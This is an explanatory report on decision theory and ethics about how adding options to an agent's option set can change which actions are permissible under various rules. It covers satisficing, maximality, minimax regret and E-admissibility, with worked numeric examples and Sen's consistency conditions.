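# How Added Options Change the Permissible Actions of Decision-Making Agents

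## What is an option set, and what makes an action permissible?

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that makes decisions, such as a person, a firm or a government, should choose. Ethics asks which of the agent's possible actions are permissible. Both fields describe a decision using an option set, which is the list of actions open to the agent, and a rule or moral view that permits some of those actions and forbids the rest. Under some rules, adding an option does no harm, as common sense suggests, since the agent can ignore it. Under others, an extra option can make permissible an action worse than any that was permissible before, or forbid a perfectly good action that used to be permissible.

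### A menu of two, then three

Suppose Ana is booking a flight and the airline offers her travel insurance for $40. She can buy the policy or skip it, and each of these actions is an *option*. Her *option set*, or menu, is the set of all the actions open to her in this decision. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020), which also uses an insurance example, specifies that the options must be feasible and mutually exclusive, and that the agent cannot avoid taking one. Doing nothing therefore counts as taking an option, so if Ana leaves the box unticked, she has skipped the insurance. A menu can also have only one option, as Ana's would if the airline sold tickets only with a policy.

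The airline now offers a second, budget policy, which costs $20 and covers less. Ana's option set grows from {standard policy, no policy} to {standard policy, budget policy, no policy}. Adding an option means that every old option stays available and at least one new one joins them. Describing an old option in more detail does not count. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) remarks that if someone can raise her left hand or her right, we may not want to count "raise a hand" as a third option. By the same reasoning, "buy the standard policy with a debit card" adds nothing to a set that already contains the standard policy.

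A *choice function* is a rule C that takes any option set S, the set of available actions, and returns a subset of it, C(S). An action is *permissible* if it belongs to C(S). The formal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences requires C(S) to contain only members of S, and at least one of them if S is not empty. For example, if Ana's rule is to take whatever is worth most to her, and the standard policy is worth more to her than no policy, then C({standard policy, no policy}) = {standard policy}.

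Some textbooks define a choice function more narrowly. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), it returns only the one option the person chooses, which suits a theory of what people buy. Permission needs the wider definition because a rule can allow any one of several actions. The essay *Rational choice* interprets C(S) as the options the chooser would be prepared to take when she must take exactly one. From a menu of apples, oranges and pears, both apples and pears belong to C(S) if she would be prepared to take either. A moral view can also supply a choice function, and then C(S) contains the options the view allows, whatever the chooser is inclined to do.

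Permissibility in this sense is relative to a rule and a menu. It is also separate from feasibility. The option set contains what Ana can do, including things she should not do, and the rule only then gets to work on it. (Gustafsson mentions an alternative notion of an option set, limited to the options that the law permits. That notion would build one kind of permission into the menu itself.)

### Acts or decisions

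Philosophers disagree about what belongs in an option set. The simplest answer is that options are the acts an agent can perform. Schwarz thinks this is almost correct, provided the acts are described in a suitable way. He imagines a walker who finds a shrub and cannot tell whether its berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so the walker can eat a blueberry. But if "eat a blueberry" were in the option set, the calculation would ignore the risk of poison and eating would look safe. The proper option is "eat a berry from this shrub".

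Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, splits the question of what one ought to do into two stages, finding the options and ranking them, and observes that philosophers have worked almost entirely on the ranking. For the first stage, he proposes that a person's options are all and only the decisions she can presently make. He motivates this view with a case, quoted in the blog post *What are our options? (again)*, in which a hiker called Jane comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden does not think she ought to ford it. On his view, she can be sure of controlling only what she decides.

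Hedden wants options to be things the agent is able to do and to depend only on her state of mind. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that nobody could have options that meet both conditions. For any person, there could be a mental duplicate who is killed by lightning in the next instant and can therefore do nothing. If options depend only on mental states, the person has the same options as the duplicate, and so has none. Koon drops the dependence on mental states, which lets bodily actions count as options again. Schwarz doubts that decisions are any easier to specify than acts, because "he decides to shoot at the target" fits thousands of slightly different ways a marksman might correct his aim.

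In this report, an option is an action the agent can perform, described without assuming anything the agent is unsure of. Whether options are actions or decisions hardly matters at an airline's checkout page, where buying an insurance policy and deciding to buy it are nearly the same. The distinction matters more when an agent acts over a longer period. Hedden uses his account to argue that only the individual decisions in a sequence of actions can be rational or irrational, not the sequence itself. This report therefore treats a series of choices as several option sets, one for each decision. Whether anyone may criticise the series as a whole remains an open question.

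### Complete and incomplete preferences

Most decision rules derive the choice function from the agent's preferences. Preferences are *complete* when, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or regards the two as exactly equal, and *incomplete* otherwise. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* notes that most applications, especially in economics, assume completeness, although people often do without it. For example, someone who must choose among five objects and knows that she likes the first best doesn't need to rank the other four.

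An agent could close some gaps in her preferences with a little more thought, because she already has a ranking that she has not noticed. She could close others in several different ways, and nothing determines in advance which one. Some gaps may not close at all, because the alternatives differ in respects that she cannot weigh against each other. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

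To an observer, a gap in preferences looks much like a tie. One way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. If Ana regards the standard policy and no policy as exactly equal, a dollar off the price should lead her to buy. If she has no ranking of money now against risk later, a dollar off may leave her just as undecided. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) addresses the experimental side of this problem.

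Gaps in an agent's preferences change what "permissible" can mean. One rule is that an option is permissible if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu. If Ana has no ranking of her two options, neither is at least as good as the other, so the rule permits neither and is not a choice function. The usual fix is a weaker rule, *maximality*, which permits an option if the agent strictly prefers no available option to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this rule always permits something as long as strict preferences do not run in a circle. It permits both of Ana's options, but "permissible" now means only that she strictly prefers nothing on the menu to the option, which is weaker than saying the option is at least as good as everything else there.

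### What "worse" can mean

The claim that an added option made the permissible actions worse is ambiguous. It can mean that the worst permissible action is worse than before, that the best permissible action is worse than before, or that an agent who always acts permissibly ends up with less. Even in a case as small as Ana's, one of these can be true while another is false.

Suppose her preferences are complete and that, counting price, cover and peace of mind, the standard policy is worth 10 to her, the budget policy 7 and no policy 6. She might follow one of three rules. Two are forms of *satisficing*, which permits any option that is good enough, with thresholds of 7 and 5. The third requires her to take the middle-priced option if there is one, and otherwise permits any option. The last column assumes that she picks at random among the permissible options.

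| Rule | Permissible from two options | Permissible from three | Worst permissible | Best permissible | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth at least 7 | standard | standard, budget | 10 → 7 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 8.5 |
| Middle price | standard, none | budget | 6 → 7 | 10 → 7 | 8 → 7 |
| Worth at least 5 | standard, none | standard, budget, none | 6 → 6 | 10 → 10 | 8 → 7.7 |

With the bar at 7, the budget policy lowers the worst permissible action by three points and leaves the best unchanged. Under the middle-price rule, the best permissible action drops from 10 to 7, while the worst improves. With the bar at 5, neither the best nor the worst changes, but Ana does slightly worse on average because she now sometimes picks a mediocre option at random.

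The rule alone does not determine the average result. If Ana always takes the best action her rule allows, she buys the standard policy before and after under either satisficing rule, and she loses nothing. If she used to skip insurance, the middle-price rule moves her up from 6 to 7. A choice function specifies which actions are permissible, but not how the agent picks among them, so the claim that an agent ends up with less always requires a further fact about the agent or about what happens after the choice. The worst permissible action matters because its value is all that someone can count on if they know only that Ana will act permissibly.

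All of these comparisons need a measure of value, which the invented numbers provide. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, it may be unable to rank the new action against the old ones, so there may be no fact about whether the worst permissible action has become worse.

A separate debate concerns whether having more options is good in itself, as a matter of freedom. Amartya Sen, whom Gustafsson quotes, gives the example of a buyer who is offered a second car much like the first but with a defective gear box. She could reasonably say that her opportunities are neither better nor worse than before. Gustafsson holds that if freedom of choice had intrinsic value, enlarging an option set could never reduce that value. He shows that this condition conflicts with others that seem equally hard to deny, and concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Someone could accept that the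 budget policy leaves Ana as free as before and still point out that her rule now allows her to take something three points worse.

### The argument from declining

The common-sense case for extra options is that Ana does not have to buy the budget policy. If she wants it, she gains, and if she does not, she can do what she would have done anyway. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes, presents nearly the same argument as the view that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin attacks. Further notes from Pomona College say that standard microeconomics is committed to the argument's conclusion, that more choice is always better than less. The essay *Harmful Options* gives a version for rational agents, in which someone who is doing X and knows that the new alternative Y is worse can always carry on with X.

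Even if we accept this argument, it shows only that Ana can still take her old best action. That is enough to prove that the addition never harms an agent whose rule permits only the best available action. But if the agent's rule permits anything good enough, the fall from 10 to 7 in the table remains, because Ana may accept the budget policy as well as decline it.

The argument also assumes, among other things, that adding an option does not change how the agent ranks the old ones. *Harmful Options* describes a luxury car that looks splendid beside a Crown Victoria, an ordinary large saloon. On a menu with a Ferrari, a Prius and a Mustang, the same car seems slow, fuel-hungry and plain by comparison. If such comparisons change what the buyer ranks first, then "go on doing what you would have done" no longer picks out the choice she would make.

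It also assumes that the agent evaluates the added option correctly. In the essay, the agent *knows* that Y is worse. A reader's comment below the essay considers an agent without this knowledge, for whom a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is preferable to one between a lady and two tigers. The second tiger cuts the chance of finding the lady from a half to a third, and an agent that cannot tell which option it is gains nothing from being free to decline it. An agent with limited computing power also uses some of it on every option it considers, which is partly why *Harmful Options* restricts the argument to highly idealised agents or situations. A chess program whose only legal move was the winning one would need just one line of code to be invincible.

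The argument also assumes that the old options keep their old results, but an option that nobody takes can still change what the others lead to. The essay's example is a computer game with an easy corridor, always visible, that bypasses every enemy. A player who refuses to use it reaches the same goal by the same hard route, but enjoys it less. Other people's reactions can have the same effect. Another comment on the essay mentions couples who would like a prenuptial agreement but would prefer that the law required one, since asking for it voluntarily may anger the other partner. In a later discussion of the same essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Harmful Options*, one participant objects that such cases do not add an option to a fixed menu, because they replace X with "X, and the other person knows that you preferred it". This seems a correct way to describe the options, but it defends the argument by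 limiting it to fewer cases, since new options in ordinary life often change the existing ones.

Finally, the argument covers only a single decision. *Rational choice* describes a drinker who wants exactly one glass of wine when choosing among none, one and two, but who takes the larger amount whenever he has only two amounts to choose between. At a party, the host offers him a glass and then, if he accepts, another. Once he has accepted the first, he will take the second too, so he ends the evening with either two glasses or none. If the host had offered only one glass, he would have had the one he wanted. He can decline at every point, and his choice between any two amounts follows his own preference.

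## Which decision rules let an added option make the permissible actions worse?

Even in a single decision, being able to decline a new option protects an agent from worse permissible actions under some decision rules but not others. The simplest rule, ranking all the options and taking the best, is also the safest.

### A fixed complete ranking

Suppose an agent ranks every option it could face, with ties allowed, and the ranking doesn't depend on the menu. Its rule permits the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu. If options are added to the menu and none are removed, every option the rule then permits is at least as good as every option on the old menu.

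To prove this, let x be permissible in T, and let y be any action in S. Since T contains S, y is also in T. x is at least as good as everything in T, so it is at least as good as y.

This means that even the worst permissible action in the larger set is at least as good as the best action in the smaller one. The argument uses no numbers and assumes nothing about the new options, which can be terrible. It does assume that the ranking is complete and that adding options does not change it.

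Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, sets out a classical test for whether a choice function could come from a fixed complete ranking. The first condition, *contraction consistency*, requires that an option permissible in a larger set stay permissible in any smaller set that contains it, so adding options never makes a rejected option permissible. The second requires that if any old option is still permissible after the addition, every previously permissible option is too. A rule that breaks either condition does not maximise any such ranking, and the proof does not cover it.

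The proof uses the agent's own ranking to measure quality, and the permissible actions can still get worse on some other scale. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) discusses Γ-maximin, a rule for agents that cannot settle on a single probability function. It ranks each option by its lowest expected value across all the probability functions that the agent admits, and this value does not depend on what else is available. An agent that admits every possible function therefore ranks options by their worst outcome. Suppose its only option pays 8 in one state of the world and 4 in another, and it then gains an option that pays 5 in both. The rule now permits only the new option, because its worst outcome is 5 rather than 4. If the states are in fact equally likely, the average payoff has dropped from 6 to 5,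 although an agent that cares only about worst outcomes is better off by 1.

### Maximality

Maximality, which permits an option unless the agent strictly prefers another available one, gives the weaker guarantee that no action permissible in the larger set T is worse than any action in the smaller set S. If an action x in T were worse than some y in S, the agent would strictly prefer y to x. Since y is also in T, maximality would not permit x there.

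In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley describes someone choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari who cannot compare their pleasures. Both are permissible. She prefers either holiday with $50 of spending money to the same holiday without it, but $50 is too little to make her prefer one kind of holiday to the other. Adding both holidays with the money to the menu makes those two the only permissible options. Adding only the safari with the money makes the plain safari impermissible, but the plain scuba trip remains permissible. This violates the condition on growing menus in Tyson's test, so no complete ranking could produce these choices. Even so, nothing she may now choose is worse than anything she could have had before.

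However, an option that is not worse than another may still not be at least as good. Suppose an agent admits two probability functions and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher on both. The agent has a single option, worth 10 on each function, and then gains another worth 11 on the first and 0 on the second. Maximality permits the new option. If the agent chooses it and the second function turns out to be accurate, the agent gives up 10 points of expected value. The proof still holds because the agent does not rank the two options, but it rules out only losses that count as worse by the agent's own preferences.

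Bradley presents the defence of the rule as the claim that an agent should turn an option down when a better one is available, and that it otherwise has no grounds for doing so. He eventually rejects the second claim because of what can happen over several choices. A stronger guarantee requires the missing comparisons between options, and an agent with incomplete preferences may have no basis for making them.

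### Satisficing

A new option may be good enough for a satisficing agent but worse than what it already had, as with Ana's budget insurance policy. If the agent accepts anything worth at least 10 and has only one option, worth 15, adding an option worth 10 lowers the value of the worst permissible action from 15 to 10, while the original option remains permissible.

Suppose a satisficing agent takes the best available option when nothing reaches 10. Its rule then permits exactly the same actions as taking the best option on a coarser scale, where every option worth more than 10 counts as 10 and the rest keep their values. The first proof therefore applies, and on the coarser scale the added option makes nothing worse. The five-point loss exists only on the finer scale. If the agent doesn't care about differences above 10, the number 15 misdescribed its values. If it does care, the loss is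 real, and satisficing needs a justification that does not appeal to indifference.

Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing into choice theory, offered a defence of it. As Tyson recounts, Simon thought that people and organisations lack the information and computing power to find the best option in most situations. An agent that stops at the first acceptable option avoids further searching, and over many decisions that might well be worth more than the points it gives up. This supports satisficing as a policy, but it doesn't show that 10 is as good as 15 when the agent can see both.

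A threshold set relative to the best available option limits how much an added option can lower the value of the worst permissible action. Suppose the agent accepts anything within three points of the best. If its only option is worth 15, the threshold is 12, so an added option worth 10 is impermissible. An added option worth 13 is permissible and lowers the value of the worst permissible action by two points. Adding options never lowers the value of the best one, so the threshold never falls, and the worst permissible action is never more than three points below the best of the old options. A fixed threshold has no such limit. If the old option is worth 100, an added option worth 10 that meets the threshold lowers the value of the worst permissible action by 90. However, an agent has to find the best option before it can set a relative threshold, and Simon thought agents often could not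 carry out that search.

Thresholds can also fall as the menu grows, so adding an option that the agent would reject can make the permissible actions worse. In Tyson's model, an agent notices fewer of its own preferences when a menu is more complicated. Suppose that w, x, y and z are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. When offered x, y and z, the agent sees that z is the best and accepts only z. When w is added, it notices only that the other three are better than w, so it accepts any of them. The value of the worst permissible action falls from 3 to 1, although w itself is impermissible. This violates contraction consistency, because x and y are permissible in the larger menu but not in the smaller one.

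Tyson also shows that if such an agent's choices satisfy the condition on growing menus, adding an option either raises the threshold above everything on the old menu or leaves it unchanged. The agent is certain to gain only if the threshold rises. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which acceptable option the agent takes, and Tyson suggests that advertising and shop displays may influence that choice.

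### Minimax regret

The *regret* of an option in a given state of the world is how far it falls short of the best option available in that state. *Minimax regret* permits the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A new option can change the regret of every old one by being the best in some state.

Suppose two states are equally likely. Option A yields 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and option B yields 8 and 4. Then someone adds option C, which yields −5 and 14.

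| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Expected value | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| C | −5 | 14 | 4.5 | n/a | 13 |

Without C, the rule permits only B. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 10 to 14, which increases B's regret in that state from 6 to 10. A's regret there also rises, from 0 to 4, but its largest regret is still 8, in state 1. So the rule now permits only A, and the agent's expected value drops from 6 to 5. C has the lowest expected value of the three. The rule picks B from {A, B} and from {B, C}, but not when all three options are available.

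This failure of contraction consistency matters in practice because the rule is used to plan flood defences, waste management and electricity networks, where it is often called "least worst regret" (Anderson and Zachary 2022, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*). The operator of Britain's electricity grid has used it in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three possible projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs are additive in each of three scenarios. The rule selects both X and Y when only those two are available, but adding Z makes it select Y alone. If we weight the three scenarios equally, Y alone has a higher average cost than X and Y together, so adding Z makes the planner's choice worse.

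They also prove that adding a single decoy can make any option the minimax-regret choice, provided that option is cheaper than all its rivals in at least one scenario. The decoy has to be extremely cheap in that scenario and very expensive in all the others. Every old option then has a large regret in that scenario, but the one that was already cheapest there has the smallest. The decoy's high costs in the other scenarios keep it from being chosen itself. In the table, C is the decoy that helps A. A firm bidding for a contract could therefore help its real proposal by submitting a second one that it never expects to build. Anderson and Zachary find that comparing each option with the median of the available options, instead of the best, prevents this particular manipulation, because one extreme entry hardly moves a median.

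Under minimax regret, adding an option that is best in no state leaves the old options' regrets unchanged, so it cannot alter the choice among them. *Maximin Safety* (2015) uses a similar result to show that minimax regret cannot produce the decoy effect in marketing, in which a product sells better once a plainly inferior version is offered beside it. Changing the choice among the old options requires an option like C, which is outstanding in one state and very bad in another.

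The case for the rule is that it requires no probabilities. Anderson and Zachary give the example of home heating in Britain, which might come to run largely on hydrogen or largely on electric heat pumps. They see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to these outcomes, and a public body that did so anyway could be accused of favouring one firm over another. Minimising the worst cost also avoids probabilities, but a single disastrous scenario can then determine the choice, even if all the options cost almost the same in that scenario. Minimising the largest regret gives weight to the scenarios in which the choice matters. In a test with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1, minimising the worst cost led to an average cost of about 0.343, and minimising the largest regret led to about 0.329. The rule also remains popular in statistics. *Dynamically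 Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) cites a growing body of work in econometrics that uses it to decide who should receive a treatment.

This defence partly answers the example in the table. The states there were equally likely, so the agent had probabilities that the rule ignored. Without them, the move from B to A is not obviously a change for the worse, since A does better in state 2 and B has the higher expected value only if the probability of state 1 is above 3/7. It is still objectionable that adding C changes the choice between A and B, because C gives the agent no information about the two states. This has no easy fix. Anderson and Zachary prove that, given at least three options and some mild assumptions, a rule based on regrets keeps its ranking of two options independent of a third only if it minimises expected cost for some set of probabilities. A planner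 who wants that independence therefore needs the probabilities that regret was supposed to make unnecessary.

In an example of regret minimisation from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player with three actions accepts only one of them, and adding a fourth makes one of the rejected actions permissible. This can't happen if the player ranks actions by their lowest expected value, because, as the paper points out, that order is the same whichever other actions are available.

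### E-admissibility

An agent that admits several probability functions can also use *E-admissibility*, which permits an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one of those functions. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that under maximality, the probability function that favours an option can vary with the rival, whereas E-admissibility requires a single function to favour the option over every rival.

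Suppose the agent admits exactly two functions, and an option is permissible if it is best on at least one of them. Option A has an expected value of 6 on both functions, while B has 10 on the first and 0 on the second. Both are permissible, since B is best on the first function and A is best on the second. Adding C, worth 0 on the first function and 10 on the second, makes A impermissible, because B is still best on the first and C is now best on the second. Under maximality, A remains permissible because it is better than B on the second function and better than C on the first.

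Before the addition, the agent could permissibly choose an action with an expected value of 6 on either function. Afterwards, the rule forbids that action, the only safe choice, and each permissible action is worth 0 on one of the functions. Still, no permissible action is worse, on every admitted function, than anything in the old set. Maximality guarantees this, and Troffaes (2018) proves in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that every E-admissible option is also maximal. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, two options are bets that pay 1 in opposite states, and a third pays 0.4 for certain. The agent admits any probability from 0.25 to 0.75 for the first state. Γ-maximin permits only the sure 0.4, while E-admissibility permits only the two bets. If one of the bets were missing, E-admissibility would permit the sure payment as well.

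Troffaes defends E-admissibility with an argument about lotteries. If an option is E-admissible, no random mixture of the other options has a higher expected value on every admitted probability function, but a maximal option can be worse than such a mixture on all of them. The sure 0.4 is an example, because an agent that flips a fair coin to decide which bet to take has a one-half chance of winning whatever the probability of the states, which is worth 0.5.

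That defence does not cover A. A coin flip between B and C is worth 5 on each function, less than A's 6, and no other lottery between B and C is worth more than 5 on both. The rule forbids A only because the agent admits exactly two functions. Schervish and colleagues make the common assumption that an agent admitting two functions also admits every mixture of them. A is then permissible again, because on the even mixture it is worth 6 while B and C are worth 5 each. If A were worth 4 on both functions, it would be impermissible with or without the mixtures, because at least one of B and C is worth 5 or more on every mixture. The lottery argument would then apply in full, since the coin flip would be worth more than A on both functions.

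A defender of maximality can reply that the coin flip was not in the option set. If it is available, it belongs there, and then maximality also forbids the sure payment of 0.4. Troffaes shows that the two rules agree whenever the option set contains all mixtures of its options and the agent admits all mixtures of its probability functions. They also agree whenever there are only two options, so they can differ only once a third is added. Another worry about the lottery argument is that once the coin has landed, the agent holds one particular bet and does not prefer it to the sure payment. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) gives a set of axioms for each rule that no other rule satisfies, so neither rule is ad hoc. In the cases here, E-admissibility seems right to forbid a safe option worth 4 if the agent could actually flip the coin, but hard to justify when it forbids one worth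 6.

### Weighted random choice

Some agents choose partly at random but favour better options. Under the *logit* rule, the probability of taking an option worth u is proportional to an exponential function of u, here exp(u/2). Every option has some chance of being chosen, so all are permissible, but adding an option can worsen the average result.

With one option worth 10 and another worth 8, the weights are about 148.4 and 54.6, so the agent takes the better option 73% of the time and averages 9.46. If ten options worth 6 are added, each has a weight of only about 20.1, but together they have 200.9, nearly half of the new total. The agent then takes the best option 37% of the time, and its average falls to 7.74. It takes both of the original options less often, though it is still about 2.7 times as likely to take the 10 as the 8.

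Even a good option can lower the average, because the new average always lies between the old average and the new option's value. Any option worth less than 9.46 therefore lowers it. For example, adding a single option worth 9 to the original pair reduces the average to 9.32, even though 9 is more than the 8 already there. The average falls less if the agent is more precise: with weights of exp(2u), adding the ten options worth 6 lowers it only from 9.96 to 9.95.

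Few people would recommend this rule to an agent that could take the best option. Its defenders mostly offer it as a description of how people choose, since people usually but not reliably pick the better option. Sheshinski (2010), in *Limits on Individual Choice*, uses it to ask how many alternatives a population should have. Extra alternatives draw some people further from the ones they value most, but because tastes differ, they also give other people an option that suits them very well. The best menu for the population as a whole balances these two effects.

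## What is option-set dependence, and is it irrational?

*Option-set dependence* means that the ranking or permissibility of options varies with which other options are available. Some of this dependence is harmless. An agent that always takes the best option may take the train when the only alternative is a bus, but not once a friend offers a lift, because the lift is better. It still ranks the train above the bus. The dependence is more puzzling when an added option changes how two existing options compare, as when adding option C changed the minimax regret choice from B to A, even though C itself was not chosen.

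In that case the rule's ranking of A and B changed with the menu. Permissibility can also change while the agent's ranking stays the same. In Bradley's holiday example, adding a safari with $50 of spending money made the plain safari impermissible under maximality but left the plain scuba trip permissible. The traveller applied the same comparisons to both menus, including her comparison of the two plain holidays, so it would take a further argument to show that she has done anything irrational.

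### Properties alpha, beta and gamma

Economists test for such shifts with conditions that relate an agent's choices from one menu to its choices from another. Three of these conditions are named with Greek letters. In the formal statements, x ∈ S means that x is an option in S, and S ⊆ T means that every option in S is also in T.

*Property alpha*, or contraction consistency, is the condition that if S ⊆ T, x ∈ S and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S). An option that is permissible in a larger set is also permissible in any smaller set that contains it. For example, the tallest person in a city is also the tallest person on her own street.

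*Property beta* is expansion consistency. If S ⊆ T and both x and y are in C(S), then x ∈ C(T) if and only if y ∈ C(T). When a set grows, two options that were both permissible must either both remain permissible or both become impermissible. If two people are tied for tallest on their street and one of them is tied for tallest in the city, so is the other.

Under *property gamma*, an option that is permissible in each of two menus is also permissible in the menu that combines them. That is, if x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T). For example, a woman who is the tallest person on her street and the tallest in her office is also the tallest in the two groups combined.

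In individual choice theory, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" usually means alpha or a similar condition, under which adding or removing unchosen options should not change what the agent chooses. In collective choice theory, the same name refers to Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two.

In 1971, Amartya Sen proved two results about which of these properties together amount to choosing by preference. Both apply when the set of options is finite and the choice function covers every menu that can be formed from it. A choice function satisfies alpha and beta exactly when it picks the top options of an *ordering*, a complete ranking that is also transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. It satisfies alpha and gamma exactly when some pairwise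 relation generates it, meaning that an option is permissible if and only if it stands in that relation to everything on the menu. This relation need not be transitive.

Alpha implies that an option permissible in a menu is also permissible when paired with each of its rivals alone. Gamma implies that an option permissible in each of those pairs is permissible in the whole menu, because the pairs together make up the menu. So under alpha and gamma, the comparisons between pairs determine which options are permissible in any menu.

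Beta can replace gamma in this argument. Suppose x survives every rival in the menu, and let z be a permissible option in that menu. By alpha, z survives x, so both are permissible in {x, z}, and beta then makes x permissible in the whole menu. Beta also makes the relation transitive. Suppose x survives y and y survives z. Something must be permissible in {x, y, z}. If y is permissible, then x is too, by the same reasoning. If z is permissible, then so is y, and therefore x. So x is permissible in every case, and by alpha it survives z.

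The traveller's choices satisfy alpha and gamma but violate beta. The relation behind them is "not worse than", which isn't transitive when there are gaps in the ranking. The plain safari is not worse than the plain scuba trip, and the scuba trip is not worse than the safari with $50, but the plain safari is worse than the safari with $50. E-admissibility also satisfies alpha, but the example with a safe option worth 6 and two risky ones violates both beta and gamma. The safe option is permissible when offered with either risky option alone but not with both, so no relation between pairs of options can reproduce the rule.

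Many agents choose a single option from every menu, so beta holds trivially because no two options are ever permissible together. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that alpha is then necessary and sufficient for the choices to come from an ordering. This is one reason the debate about option-set dependence has mostly been about alpha.

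### The cake and the invitation

The best-known counterexamples to alpha come from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993). In one, a guest offered a small and a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but takes the medium one if there is also a large slice. This violates alpha because the medium slice is permissible for him among the three but not between the two. His choices also violate gamma. Offered only the small and large slices, he would take the small one, so he chooses the small slice from each pair that includes it but not from all three.

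In Sen's other example, someone can either have tea at an acquaintance's home or stay away, and she goes. When he offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. Staying away is permissible only when the options include cocaine, so this violates alpha too.

The two cases have different causes. The guest follows a social norm against taking the largest slice, and he needs the menu to work out which slice that is. The visitor learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine, and she would have stayed away from the start if she had known it. One way to separate such cases is to hold information fixed. If the visitor already knows that her host keeps cocaine in the house, his offer doesn't change her choice, and the violation disappears. The guest's violation remains, because he still wouldn't take the medium slice from a plate of two, however much he knew about the cake in advance.

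In an older example, from Luce and Raiffa in 1957, the added option also provides information. A diner orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. Suppose he takes frog's legs as a sign of a skilled kitchen. Chicken is worth 6 to him whoever cooks it, while steak is worth 10 from a good cook and 2 from a bad one. If he puts the chance of a good cook at 0.4, steak has an expected value of 5.2, so he orders chicken. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 0.8, steak's expected value rises to 8.4, so he orders steak. He maximises expected value both times, and the values he assigns to good steak, bad steak and chicken stay the same.

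None of these people seems irrational, and the added option often leaves them better off. The large slice, which the guest never takes, allows him to eat a medium slice instead of a small one. The frog's legs raise the value of the diner's best order from 6 to 8.4. The decoy in minimax regret has the opposite effect, yet all of these cases violate alpha, so we cannot tell from the violation alone whether the added option did any harm.

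Sen draws a stronger conclusion, that we cannot tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. A second guest might make the same choices as the polite guest but want as much cake as possible and not care about manners. He would get less cake than he could have from both plates, while the same choices suit the polite guest's aims. Since the two guests choose identically, no condition stated purely in terms of choices could be met by one and violated by the other.

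### Describing the options more finely

Defenders of alpha usually reply that these examples describe the options too coarsely. To a guest who cares about manners, taking the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate is a different option from taking it when there is also a larger one, so he has not reversed any choice. Likewise, having tea with a host who offers only tea is a different option from having tea with a host who also offers cocaine.

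Baccelli and Mongin find that this strategy saves alpha only trivially. If every option's description includes the menu it came from, the menu of two slices is no longer part of the menu of three. Alpha compares a menu with a larger one that contains it, and no such pair remains, so the condition holds only because it has nothing to apply to. It also becomes impossible to ask what happens when someone adds an option, because bringing out a large slice now replaces both of the old options with new ones.

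The same trick works for any behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, prove this by replacing each option x with a pair: x and the menu on which it appears. Each new option then occurs on exactly one menu, so no two choices can conflict, and some preference relation fits them all, even if the agent chose at random. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits John Broome with the point that unlimited redescription leaves the requirements of rationality empty. In response to this worry, *What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a paper in *Synthese*, holds that any account of what agents choose should keep contraction and expansion consistency plausible while leaving it possible to violate them.

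A defender of alpha therefore needs to limit redescription. One proposal, also from Broome, is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If caring about politeness is rational, taking the largest slice counts as a different outcome from taking a middle slice. But if nobody has a reason to care about the day, taking a slice on a Monday counts as the same outcome as taking it on a Tuesday. This restores some content to alpha, but it requires us to decide first which preferences are rational, which is close to what Sen said we would have to do.

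The strategy seems more successful with information than with norms. The diner is unsure how skilled the cook is, and we can describe the diner's options as bets on that skill without mentioning the menu. Alpha then applies to any set of choices the diner makes with the same beliefs, and he could still violate it. The guest's case involves no such unknown fact. Taking the medium slice is rude because there is no larger one, so any description that captures the rudeness has to mention the menu.

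### Two factories

Moral beliefs create a harder case for redescription. Sarah could open a factory with low labour standards in a poor region, or open none. She thinks she may do either, since the factory would be better for the workers than no factory. Then she gains the option to open one with high standards instead. She now thinks opening the low-standards factory would be wrong, because she could treat the workers properly. She still thinks she may open no factory.

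Suppose the low-standards factory would earn Sarah 3, the high-standards one would lose her 2, and opening neither would earn her 0. She takes the most profitable option that she thinks permissible. When only the low-standards factory is possible, she opens it. When the high-standards factory is also possible, she no longer thinks the low-standards one permissible, and she opens neither because the high-standards one would lose money. She therefore chooses to open nothing from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates alpha. If the workers would gain 5 from the low-standards factory, adding an option that Sarah rejects leaves her 3 worse off and the workers 5 worse off.

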